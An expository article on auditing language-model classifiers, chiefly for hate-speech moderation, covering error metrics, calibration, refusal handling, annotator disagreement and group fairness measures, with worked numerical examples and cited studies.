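# Auditing language-model classifiers for fairness, calibration and ideological consistency

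## What an audit of a language-model classifier measures

A language-model classifier is a language model that a developer has prompted or fine-tuned to assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as hateful or not hateful. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) lists current uses including content moderation, hiring, clinical decision support, financial risk assessment and legal document analysis. The classifications affect individual people, and laws such as the EU AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools now require audits of some of these systems. An audit is an independent check of one system against a stated standard, so that someone is accountable for the result.

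A classifier with good accuracy can still make most of its mistakes on one group of people, assign far too much confidence to its labels, or change those labels depending on the politics of the prompt. Most studies that examine these problems together are about hate speech, so it is the main example here.

### From prompt to verdict

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A prompt and a short list of allowed answers turn it into a classifier. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Meta. The prompt combines a task instruction, the policy text and the content under review, and the model returns a label of "violation" or "no violation".

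The verdicts in this arrangement depend heavily on the policy text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. A developer can change the classifier by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Older moderation classifiers are not given the policy and must learn it from thousands of labelled examples, though OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

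The token probabilities also supply a confidence, meaning the probability the classifier attaches to its verdict. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), a study of medical images, shows the simplest way to get one. The prompt asks for a single word, yes or no, and the researchers read off the probability of each and rescale the two so that they sum to one:

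$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{raw}}(\text{yes})}{p_{\text{raw}}(\text{yes}) + p_{\text{raw}}(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a raw probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the score is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. The same study also tested asking the model to write its probability as a number, which is the only option when a commercial service hides the token probabilities and the auditor can collect only one answer per item.

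The operator picks a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. The item above is a yes at a threshold of 0.5 but a no at 0.7. Liu and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose theirs, aiming to meet a target for either false positives or false negatives.

This gets harder with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the label before the model gives it, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 whether or not the label is right. On one of their three tasks, Liu and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to make 90% of flags correct caught only 5% of the violations. They then prompted the model to give a first label, work through some sub-questions and give a final label. Scoring with this template caught 59% of the violations, with 90% of flags still correct. On another task, they sampled several chains of reasoning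 per item and averaged the probabilities. The gain was smaller and levelled off after about four samples.

So the same underlying model can be a good or a bad classifier depending on choices that its name doesn't reveal. Here, "configuration" means everything that determines the verdicts: the model version, the prompt, any persona in it (an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person), the settings, the threshold, and the rule for handling refusals to answer. Other software often determines what happens to the post afterwards. At Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system selects whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

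### Right and wrong verdicts

The reference label is the category an audit treats as correct for an item, usually based on the judgment of human annotators. If 100 of 1,000 posts have the reference label "hateful", a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate because it gets the other 900 right, but it finds none of the hate speech. Google's machine-learning course makes the same point with a rarer category. If 1% of items are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate.

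Now suppose a second classifier flags 120 of the same 1,000 posts. There are four ways for a verdict to compare with the reference label, and Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* lays them out in the standard grid, here with numbers for this classifier:

| | Post is hateful | Post is not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 70 true positives | 50 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 30 false negatives | 850 true negatives |

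The classifier's accuracy is (70 + 850)/1,000, or 92%, only two points higher than that of a classifier that never flags a post. Rates that count the two kinds of mistake separately show the difference between them more clearly. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, is 70/100, or 70%, compared with zero for the classifier that never flags. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it flags, is 50/900, or about 5.6%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 70/120, or about 58%. All three depend on the threshold. Raising it never adds flagged posts, so recall and the false positive rate fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises.

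Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items whose reference label is positive, which is 10% in this example. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 93% if half the posts were hateful. If one in a hundred were, it would be about 11%, meaning that nearly nine out of ten flags would be mistakes.

Research datasets probably contain a much higher proportion of hate speech than most platforms do. In Hate-Identity, a collection that sorts hate speech by the group it targets, 47,968 of 159,872 examples (30%) are hateful. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, used that collection and balanced it to include equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts for each of ten target groups. Balancing is a sensible way to compare groups, but precision measured on a balanced set will overstate how precise a classifier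 is when most of the posts it sees are harmless.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission still lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among what online services should report each year. A service running the classifier that never flags anything could truthfully report 90% accuracy and a 10% error rate. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate either, and that the absence of precision and recall from the required metrics is getting hard to justify.

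### What makes a measurement an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. The assessors must be operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be a concrete system, ideally a deployed one. Recall and precision reported on a public dataset would be only a benchmark score. The review counted 341 academic studies as audits and excluded papers that study fairness or performance in the abstract, with no link to any consequence.

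An audit of a language-model classifier has to identify a full configuration as its target. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems that platforms could use to detect hate speech, from dedicated moderation services to general-purpose models, and found that how a post is classified depends heavily on the system used. A finding about one system is therefore weak evidence about another. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, quotes an older definition that already required "a fixed algorithm or defined model within a system". For a prompted model, the prompt and the threshold have to be fixed too.

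Expectations can be a loose list of principles or an exact number, which is what Biswas and colleagues use. Their auditor compares how often the classifier flags content about two groups, and calls the system fair if the difference is within a tolerance set by whoever commissioned the audit. In one of their tests, on a public dataset of online comments, the model flagged comments about Muslims about 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. The same result would fail with a tolerance of 10 points and pass with 25, so the standard has to be written down before testing starts.

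Accountability is what audits most often lack. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering possible harms, setting the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results to people who can use them. A benchmark covers the third stage. In their survey, only a subset of audits led to the accountability that the auditors wanted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a weak audit gives a system undeserved credibility.

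The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) builds a consequence into its audits. The largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and 19 providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the provider has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the recommendations or justifies not doing so (Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). These audits test compliance with the whole law, so a classifier's error rates are at most a small part of them.

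Companies' own tests are more relevant to language-model classifiers, but they are less like audits. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits the company to comparing each new system with its most experienced reviewers and to deploying only models that meet specific accuracy benchmarks. These checks are reasonable, and they would amount to an audit if people outside the engineering team ran them against a stated standard and someone had to act on a bad result.

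### Three questions about the verdicts

Fairness is about who bears the errors. Suppose that 50 of the 100 hateful posts in the example attack one group and 50 attack another, and that the classifier catches 45 of the first set and 25 of the second. Overall recall is still 70% and accuracy still 92%, but recall is 90% for one group and 50% for the other, so people in the second group still see half of the abuse aimed at them. False positives can be just as uneven, which harms the people whose acceptable posts are removed. Fairness matters most directly to the decision whether to let the classifier remove posts. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites as a model an audit of commercial facial-analysis systems that became influential by breaking down errors in this way. The audit found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

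A calibration audit measures whether a classifier's confidence is reliable. When a calibrated classifier gives verdicts with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. If the classifier in the example attached 90% confidence to each of its 120 flags, its operator would expect about 12 mistakes, but there are 50. Calibration matters most for deciding which cases go to human review. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), an early study of confidence in hate-speech detection, proposed using low confidence to filter out wrong answers. A platform can let software act on confident verdicts and send doubtful ones to people, but if the classifier is overconfident, the software will act on mistakes that a reviewer might have caught.

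Ideological consistency concerns whether a classifier's verdict depends on politics, either through the framing of the prompt or through the politics of the people a post attacks. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) gave models personas from the extremes of a political test and had them classify the same harmful and harmless content. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but they did change which content the models labelled harmful. On a politically targeted task, they tended to play down harm directed at the opposing side. An operator who compares two prompts by accuracy alone could therefore treat them as interchangeable and pick a political slant without knowing it. The slant can also come from training. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) gives examples where left-leaning models flagged a post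 condemning same-sex marriage but not one mocking a "typical white guy", while right-leaning models did the reverse.

These measures do not replace recall and precision. A classifier that never flags anything is useless, yet it has identical error rates for every group and gives the same verdict under any political framing. If it attaches 90% confidence to each "not hateful" verdict, it is also calibrated on the 1,000 posts as a whole.

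Research on fairness, calibration and ideological consistency developed largely separately. Arguments over how to measure unfair treatment of groups go back to the American civil rights era and revived after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Calibration comes from statistics and forecasting. Work on the politics of language models is only a few years old, and much of it began with questionnaires rather than classification tasks. Hate-speech detection is one task that involves all three properties, and *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025), a study of that task, called for audits that cover them together.

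## Fixing the system, the reference labels and the groups before testing

Before testing, an auditor has to decide which system to test, what to do when it gives no usable answer, which labels count as correct and which groups' errors to compare. Each decision can change the result even if the classifier stays the same, so an auditor who makes these decisions after seeing the results can unintentionally choose the outcome.

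### A model's name does not identify the system

A commercial model can usually be reached through its website or through its programming interface (API), which lets software send it requests. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 behave the same way through both. They wrote 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 in each of five categories: religion, political ideology, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed category that included violence and drugs. They sent each one to both models by both routes, with the same opening instruction, from one place in California during one week in October 2025. Judges then decided which of each model's two answers was more moderated, meaning more filtered or evasive.

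| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All the judges found a difference in the same direction, but its size depends mostly on the judge, and the human judges' counts are small enough that the difference between them could be chance. A separate classifier that scored each answer on its own reversed the pattern for Gemini, labeling 89% of the API answers and 78% of the web answers as moderated. The researchers collected only one answer per statement by each route, at settings that allow random variation, so two runs through the same API might also have differed somewhat. The lengths of the answers are better evidence that the routes differ. Gemini's API answers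 were 34% longer on average than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers.

This study examined the models' own answers, so it doesn't show that a classifier would flag different posts through the two routes. It still gives good reason to test a classifier through the route its operator uses. The study also bears directly on classification, because when Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as a judge through the API, it blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

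A further problem is that a general model name such as gpt-4o points to whatever version is current, whereas a dated name refers to a particular snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software built on language models, classes using the general name as a defect because the system's behaviour can change even if the code doesn't. Snapshots are better, but they don't guarantee stability either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times on a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 and eight times again in June. The measured effect was large in May and zero in every June run, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. This is one small case, but it is worrying for anyone who plans to certify a classifier and leave it running for a year.

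A change can also affect some measurements but not others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run when the researchers later tried to recreate the setup. Because reasoning makes label probabilities more extreme, such a shift could invalidate a calibration result even if accuracy barely changed.

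*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on one scientific task for 18 months and saw errors jump within a day of a change at the provider. It advises researchers to report exact version names and test dates. An auditor can also run a small fixed set of items at the beginning and end of testing. If the verdicts differ more between those runs than between two runs on the same day, the system probably changed during the audit.

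### When the classifier gives no verdict

A model asked to answer "hateful" or "not hateful" sometimes refuses or replies in a format that the software can't read. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to rewrite hateful or toxic posts in clean language, and refusals were most common on a dataset whose posts often name social groups. Models also refuse when they only have to pick a label, though probably less often. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines images and text, reports such refusals, including for harmless counter-speech (posts that answer or condemn hate).

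The auditor can leave refusals out, count them as errors or report them as a third outcome. For example, suppose a model is given 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and refuses to classify 60, of which 40 are hateful. It flags 50 of the 60 hateful posts it classifies and wrongly flags 40 of the 880 acceptable ones. The table adds two more rules for counting refusals, based on what an operator's software might do with a refused post.

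| Rule for the 60 refusals | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94.7% | 83% | 4.5% |
| Count them as errors | 89.0% | 50% | 6.7% |
| Treat them as "hateful" | 93.0% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Treat them as "not hateful" | 91.0% | 50% | 4.4% |

Accuracy changes by almost six points although the model's answers stay the same. When refusals count as errors, this classifier's accuracy falls below the 90% achieved by a classifier that never flags anything.

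Leaving out refusals can distort comparisons between groups even more. Suppose that 50 of the hateful posts attack one group and 50 attack another, and that the model refuses to classify 30 of the first 50 but only 10 of the second. It flags 17 of the remaining 20 for the first group and 33 of the remaining 40 for the second. With refusals left out, recall is 85% and 83%, which looks fair. But if refused posts stay online, the classifier has caught 34% of the abuse aimed at the first group and 66% of the abuse aimed at the second.

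Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in real data in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, although their models were writing free answers, not classifying. They asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone, varying the person's nationality (American or North Korean) and mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while the other two models never refused. Many bias audits would delete those refusals before scoring. Including them didn't help, because the scoring tools mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without the refusals, one automated judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including them lowered the ratio to 2.03, which made the treatment of North Koreans look better even though the model refused their prompts more often.

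Even counting refusals is easy to get wrong. Kashif and colleagues counted them by searching for phrases such as "I can't". On a second set of prompts, their original filter missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe. Correcting the filter raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76.

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a model can look fair on question-and-answer tests by declining to answer. Such tests often ask the model to choose between groups and measure bias in its choices. The paper cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 declined 98% of the time on BBQ, a widely used test of this type. It argues that a good score may show only that safety training has taught the model to decline, while unfair preferences remain and can influence other decisions. This seems too harsh for some BBQ questions, where the text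 gives no basis for choosing and "unknown" is the right answer. The argument is stronger for a moderation classifier, because every post needs a decision and a refusal just passes that decision to the surrounding software or a human reviewer.

The best default is probably to report refusals as a separate outcome for each group, as Kashif and colleagues recommend, and then to calculate recall and the false positive rate under the operator's actual rule for handling refusals. Counting refusals as errors makes sense when the operator has no fallback. Leaving them out is harmless only if they are rare in every group, which an auditor has to check by counting them.

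Researchers often work around refusals and badly formatted answers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) repeated the request whenever a model returned a badly formatted answer. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) used software to force Mistral's output into a fixed format because the model refused so often, which also changed the setting that controls randomness. These fixes are sensible in research, but they are appropriate in an audit only if the deployed classifier uses them too, because otherwise the auditor has tested a different configuration.

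### Whose judgment counts as correct

Anyone who calculates recall or a false positive rate assumes that the reference labels are correct. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, a common research dataset, as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier they trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate on the test posts. It was 80% accurate on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% accurate on the rest.

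That 58% is less bad than it sounds, because when three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them matches the majority label only 67% of the time. Some of the classifier's "errors" on disputed posts match the label that one annotator chose, so an audit should report results for agreed and disputed posts separately.

Careless annotation probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had marked sets of words with more than half in common. These pairs apparently noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

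Where people draw the line on hate speech depends partly on who they are. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), an analysis of several toxicity and hate-speech datasets, links polarised labels to annotators' ethnicity and gender. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans in 2019, and people on the left rated them about 6 points more hateful on a 100-point scale than people on the right did. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, asked 13,475 people in ten countries what a platform should do about one plainly hateful post. Support for removing it or suspending its author ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. Left and right differed by 14 to 24 points in eight of the countries, but not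 clearly in Slovakia or South Africa.

Much of the disagreement between annotators might be a difference in strictness. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, American partisans largely agreed on which kinds of hate speech to remove, though Democrats wanted to remove more of it. If two groups of annotators rank posts in the same order, an auditor can represent both by testing the classifier at a stricter and a looser threshold.

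That won't work when the disagreement depends on the content. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* summarises earlier findings that conservative annotators see anti-Black speech as less toxic and African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as more toxic. Among the 34 people who labelled election posts for Wang and colleagues, conservatives applied the hate-speech label more often, the reverse of the usual pattern. Munzert and colleagues found that Americans judged attacks on their own political camp more harshly, with no significant effect in Germany. In *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice*, raters' politics were related to their labels for stereotypes but not for hateful language, though only eight raters gave their politics, and they were liberal on average.

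Majority vote is therefore less neutral than it looks. Suppose ten people label a post that attacks a minority, and three of them belong to it. If those three call the post hateful and the other seven don't, the reference label is "not hateful". A classifier that agrees with the three is marked down for a false positive, and one that always agrees with the seven gets a perfect score. The view of the largest group of annotators becomes the standard, and usually nobody can check which group that was. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 datasets reported nothing about their annotators' demographics, and only three reported political leanings. Forty-eight used a simple majority rule, and nine threw out disputed items, which removes the hardest cases and inflates the score of any classifier tested on the rest.

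Still, a single label is sometimes right. *Web(er) of Hate* repeats a useful distinction between prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one interpretation, and descriptive guidelines, under which they give their own opinions. A platform that enforces a written policy can reasonably treat disagreement among trained reviewers as error and settle it by discussion. A majority vote among untrained people giving their own opinions does not justify a single label in the same way.

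With separate labels for each annotator group, the auditor could score the classifier twice on the post in the example, once against the seven and once against the three. This is the most direct way to see whose judgment a classifier matches. It requires enough annotators from each group and data about them that most datasets lack. Group labels can also hide disagreement within a group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, warns that simply dividing people into insiders and outsiders misses how much members of a community differ among themselves.

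Soft labels keep the proportions of the annotators' votes, so a post that two of three annotators call hateful gets a label of 0.67. They matter most for calibration. A classifier that assigns this post a probability of 0.67 matches the annotators' split, but an auditor who scores it against the majority label will call it underconfident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this point and recommends also comparing the model's probabilities with the full spread of human answers. However, a few votes give only a rough estimate of that spread. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which kept five listeners' votes on each recording, does not claim that they show what a whole population would say. Recall and the false positive rate also require yes-or-no labels, so the auditor still has to choose a cut-off.

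Preserving annotators' disagreement in training doesn't settle disputed labels either. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a second classifier on soft labels and a third to predict each annotator's label, then averaged the third's predictions. Neither did better on disputed posts than the classifier trained on majority labels. The third was much less confident when it got the boundary between hateful and offensive wrong, at 0.50 on average compared with 0.71 for the majority-label classifier. That would help an operator who sends doubtful cases to reviewers, but someone still has to make the contested judgment.

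An auditor who keeps every individual vote doesn't have to choose just one method. The auditor can measure error rates against the policy's own label, or against the majority label if the policy gives none, and use the spread of votes to measure calibration. Where a dataset identifies labels from the people a post attacks, the auditor should compare those labels separately.

Machine-made labels need particular care. Wang and colleagues used majority votes among language models to label nearly 100,000 election posts, and had people label a sample of 1,000. Testing another language model on the full set would mostly measure how well it agrees with other language models. In medical imaging, *False Confidence* (2026) found that labels from a model inflated a new model's score by about 8 points on the standard 100-point measure of overlap, because both models had learned from the same expert examples.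 Using those labels could also reverse a verdict on fairness.

### The definition behind the labels and the one in the prompt

Even when annotators all agree, their labels reflect only the question they were asked. Hateful Memes, a dataset of images with text, labels each meme as hateful or not. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of these memes, separating rude tone from intolerant content. The original labels had caught most intolerance towards identity groups but largely missed political intolerance. An auditor who used the original labels to test political consistency would penalise a classifier for flagging political intolerance that the labels missed.

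The classifier's prompt may also define the category it is asked to detect. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, put seven definitions of hate speech into an otherwise identical prompt and ran 3,728 test posts through two small models. Llama 3's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false positive rate was 32% with a definition based on Reddit's policy and 47% with one based on Croatian criminal law. With the Croatian definition, Qwen 2.5 instead had its lowest false positive rate (21%), but it missed 18% of the hateful posts, compared with 3% with the Reddit definition.

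Dragomir used the same reference labels for all seven definitions, so some of the apparent errors could be correct applications of a definition that the labels don't follow. For example, a model told to flag only public incitement should leave some insults unflagged. This mismatch can't explain why one definition made Llama flag more and Qwen flag less, so the models also respond differently to the same text.

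Melis and colleagues also got mixed results with three models and three datasets. They collected 20 definitions, most of them from the research literature, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target of the hate or its possible consequences. They then combined these elements into new definitions. With more detailed definitions, the models missed less hate speech in some cases and produced fewer false positives in others, and the effect varied by model. An auditor can't assume that a longer definition will work better, or that one tuned on one model will work as well on another. It is therefore reasonable to test with the operator's exact policy text and have people label the posts under the same text.

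Asking about narrower qualities might make labels easier to agree on. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026), in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, found that Llama and Qwen models' ratings of insult and humiliation tracked human ratings well, but their ratings of respect and hate speech tended to move in the opposite direction from human ratings. Combining the models' ratings of separate attributes predicted human hate-speech scores better than asking the models for a score directly.

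### Which groups to compare

Most audits of hate-speech detection compare a classifier's performance across the groups that posts are about. Low recall leaves a group's members exposed to abuse, and a high false positive rate suppresses ordinary discussion of the group. These comparisons are the easiest to make because the text usually names the group.

An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier treats attacks on liberals and conservatives alike must first decide whether attacks on political groups count as hate speech, and apply that decision to both. The definition of hate speech used in Hateful Memes lists religion, race, disability and several other characteristics, but not political affiliation. The public also seems to see a difference. Munzert and colleagues' respondents rated posts attacking Muslim immigrants about 7 points more hateful than posts attacking conservatives.

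Comparing results by author reveals a different harm, the removal of people's own acceptable posts, which can affect even a group that is well protected as a target. With the most basic of Dragomir's definitions, Llama 3 correctly cleared only 3% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and with the best definition it cleared 34%. For reclaimed slurs, the range was 38% to 65%. Many people who write such posts belong to the group that the words attack. An audit sorted only by target would count these mistakes but would not show that the classifier was wrongly flagging posts by the people it was meant to protect.

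Platforms often don't know who their authors are, and the gaps can be larger for some groups than for others. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need a baseline to interpret results from such data. It compares how often an audit's recommendation changed when group labels were missing with how often it changed anyway between two runs with complete labels. An auditor of a classifier could make the same comparison and report the share of authors in each group whose identity is known.

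Annotators are another separate group, and comparing them shows whose judgment the classifier reproduces. The effect of an annotator's identity on the labels can depend on the target's identity. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used a dataset that describes both annotators and targets, and found widespread biases that varied with the identities of each. Averaging over all annotators or all targets can hide these biases.

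Dialect and language can partly stand in for authorship, since they are visible in the text. An auditor might compare false positive rates for posts in African American English and in standard American English, but the reference labels may themselves be biased. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative raters scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, though white and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. If a dataset's labels contain that bias, a classifier that flags the dialect too readily will match those labels, and its false positive rate will look normal. To detect this, the auditor needs new labels from people who know the dialect well.

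## Measuring fairness between groups

After choosing the groups, an auditor has to decide what to compare between them. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about group A, 200 of them hateful, and 1,000 posts about group B, 100 of them hateful. For each group, the platform's classifier flags 80% of the hateful posts and 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Posts about group A | Posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
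| Hateful posts | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 45 |
| Flagging rate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% |

This classifier is perfectly fair by recall and false positive rate, but not by flagging rate or precision. An imperfect classifier generally can't equalise all four across groups when base rates differ, so the auditor needs to know which complaint each measure fits.

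### Comparing rates

Members of a group may complain that posts about them are taken down more often than posts about other people. The flagging rate measures this, and researchers call equal flagging rates across groups demographic parity. Biswas and colleagues applied it to comments about Muslims and Christians. It requires no reference labels, so the auditor avoids the dispute over whose judgment counts. But it misleads when one group attracts more abuse than another. Group A gets twice as much hate as group B, so a good classifier should flag more posts about it. Cutting group A's flags from 200 to 125 would mean dropping 75. Only 40 of the 200 are mistakes, so at least 35 hateful posts would go back online.

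US employment regulators make this comparison with the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) explains that a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a similar ratio, which compares each group with the most favoured one, but does not require them to act if the audit finds a gap. The EEOC plans to rescind most of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, though National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued the final rule.

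The ratio works poorly for moderation because the same 2,000 verdicts can pass or fail depending on which outcome the auditor counts. Dividing group B's flagging rate by group A's gives 0.63, which fails the test. But the favourable outcome for a post is to stay online, and 80% of posts about group A and 87.5% of posts about group B do. The ratio of those rates is 0.91, which passes.

The false positive rate is the relevant measure for people whose ordinary posts disappear, and recall is the relevant measure for people who keep seeing abuse of their own group. Either one misleads if the auditor reports it alone. For example, a classifier that flags every post has equal (and perfect) recall for all groups.

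Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal. If $Y$ is the reference label, $\hat{Y}$ the verdict and $G$ the group, with 1 meaning hateful and 0 not hateful, the requirement is:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

This is probably the best general standard for moderation, but a classifier that never flags anything also meets it. Meeting the standard also doesn't equalise people's exposure to abuse. In the example, 40 hateful posts about group A stay online, compared with 20 about group B.

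Precision is the relevant measure when authors and reviewers complain that flags on one topic are often wrong. One in five of this classifier's flags on posts about group A is a mistake, compared with more than one in three for group B. But a classifier can have high precision for a group because it flags only the crudest attacks and misses the rest. A balanced test set inflates precision and can also hide the gap between groups. If half the test posts about each group were hateful, this classifier's precision would be 94% for both.

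All these measures depend on the threshold, which is a problem when a company sells scores and lets customers set their own. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) compares groups by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random acceptable one. The fairness gap is one group's AUC minus the other's. It shows whether the classifier ranks posts about both groups equally well, but it can miss a plain bias. If a classifier added 0.2 to the score of every post about group A, the group's AUC wouldn't change because those posts would stay in the same order, but more acceptable posts about that group would cross any fixed threshold.

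An audit of a deployed classifier should report recall and the false positive rate for each group at the threshold the operator uses. It should also give the base rates on the platform so that readers can calculate precision.

### Why a selection ratio was not enough in hiring

Gaebler and colleagues used the adverse impact ratio to study real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5, based on their résumés and interview transcripts, and counted everyone at or above a cut-off as selected. The model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants at a cut-off of 5, but less often at a cut-off of 4. At a cut-off of 3, the selection rates were nearly equal. The researchers later repeated the analysis with 11 models, and their *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender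 disparities"* reports that almost all of them could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, an article about the study, describes these ratios as too imprecise for strong conclusions. Only about 80 of the applicants were Hispanic, so a few ratings could shift that group's ratio noticeably. More applicants would have made the ratios more precise, but selection rates still couldn't have separated biased ratings from accurate ones, because the women and minority applicants might have been better qualified on average. Comparing error rates would have required reference labels for who deserved the job, which the researchers didn't have.

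The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name, pronouns and title. The qualifications stayed the same, so a consistent difference in ratings had to come from the details that signalled race and gender. Most models rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. Selection rates differed by a few percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews or changed the location to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

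A classifier can pass a name-swap test and still penalise people for a dialect or a previous job that correlates with their group. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a hiring system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. A name-swap test would find no bias in this system. But when they removed those details from real applications, the adverse impact ratios hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from the rest of the text.

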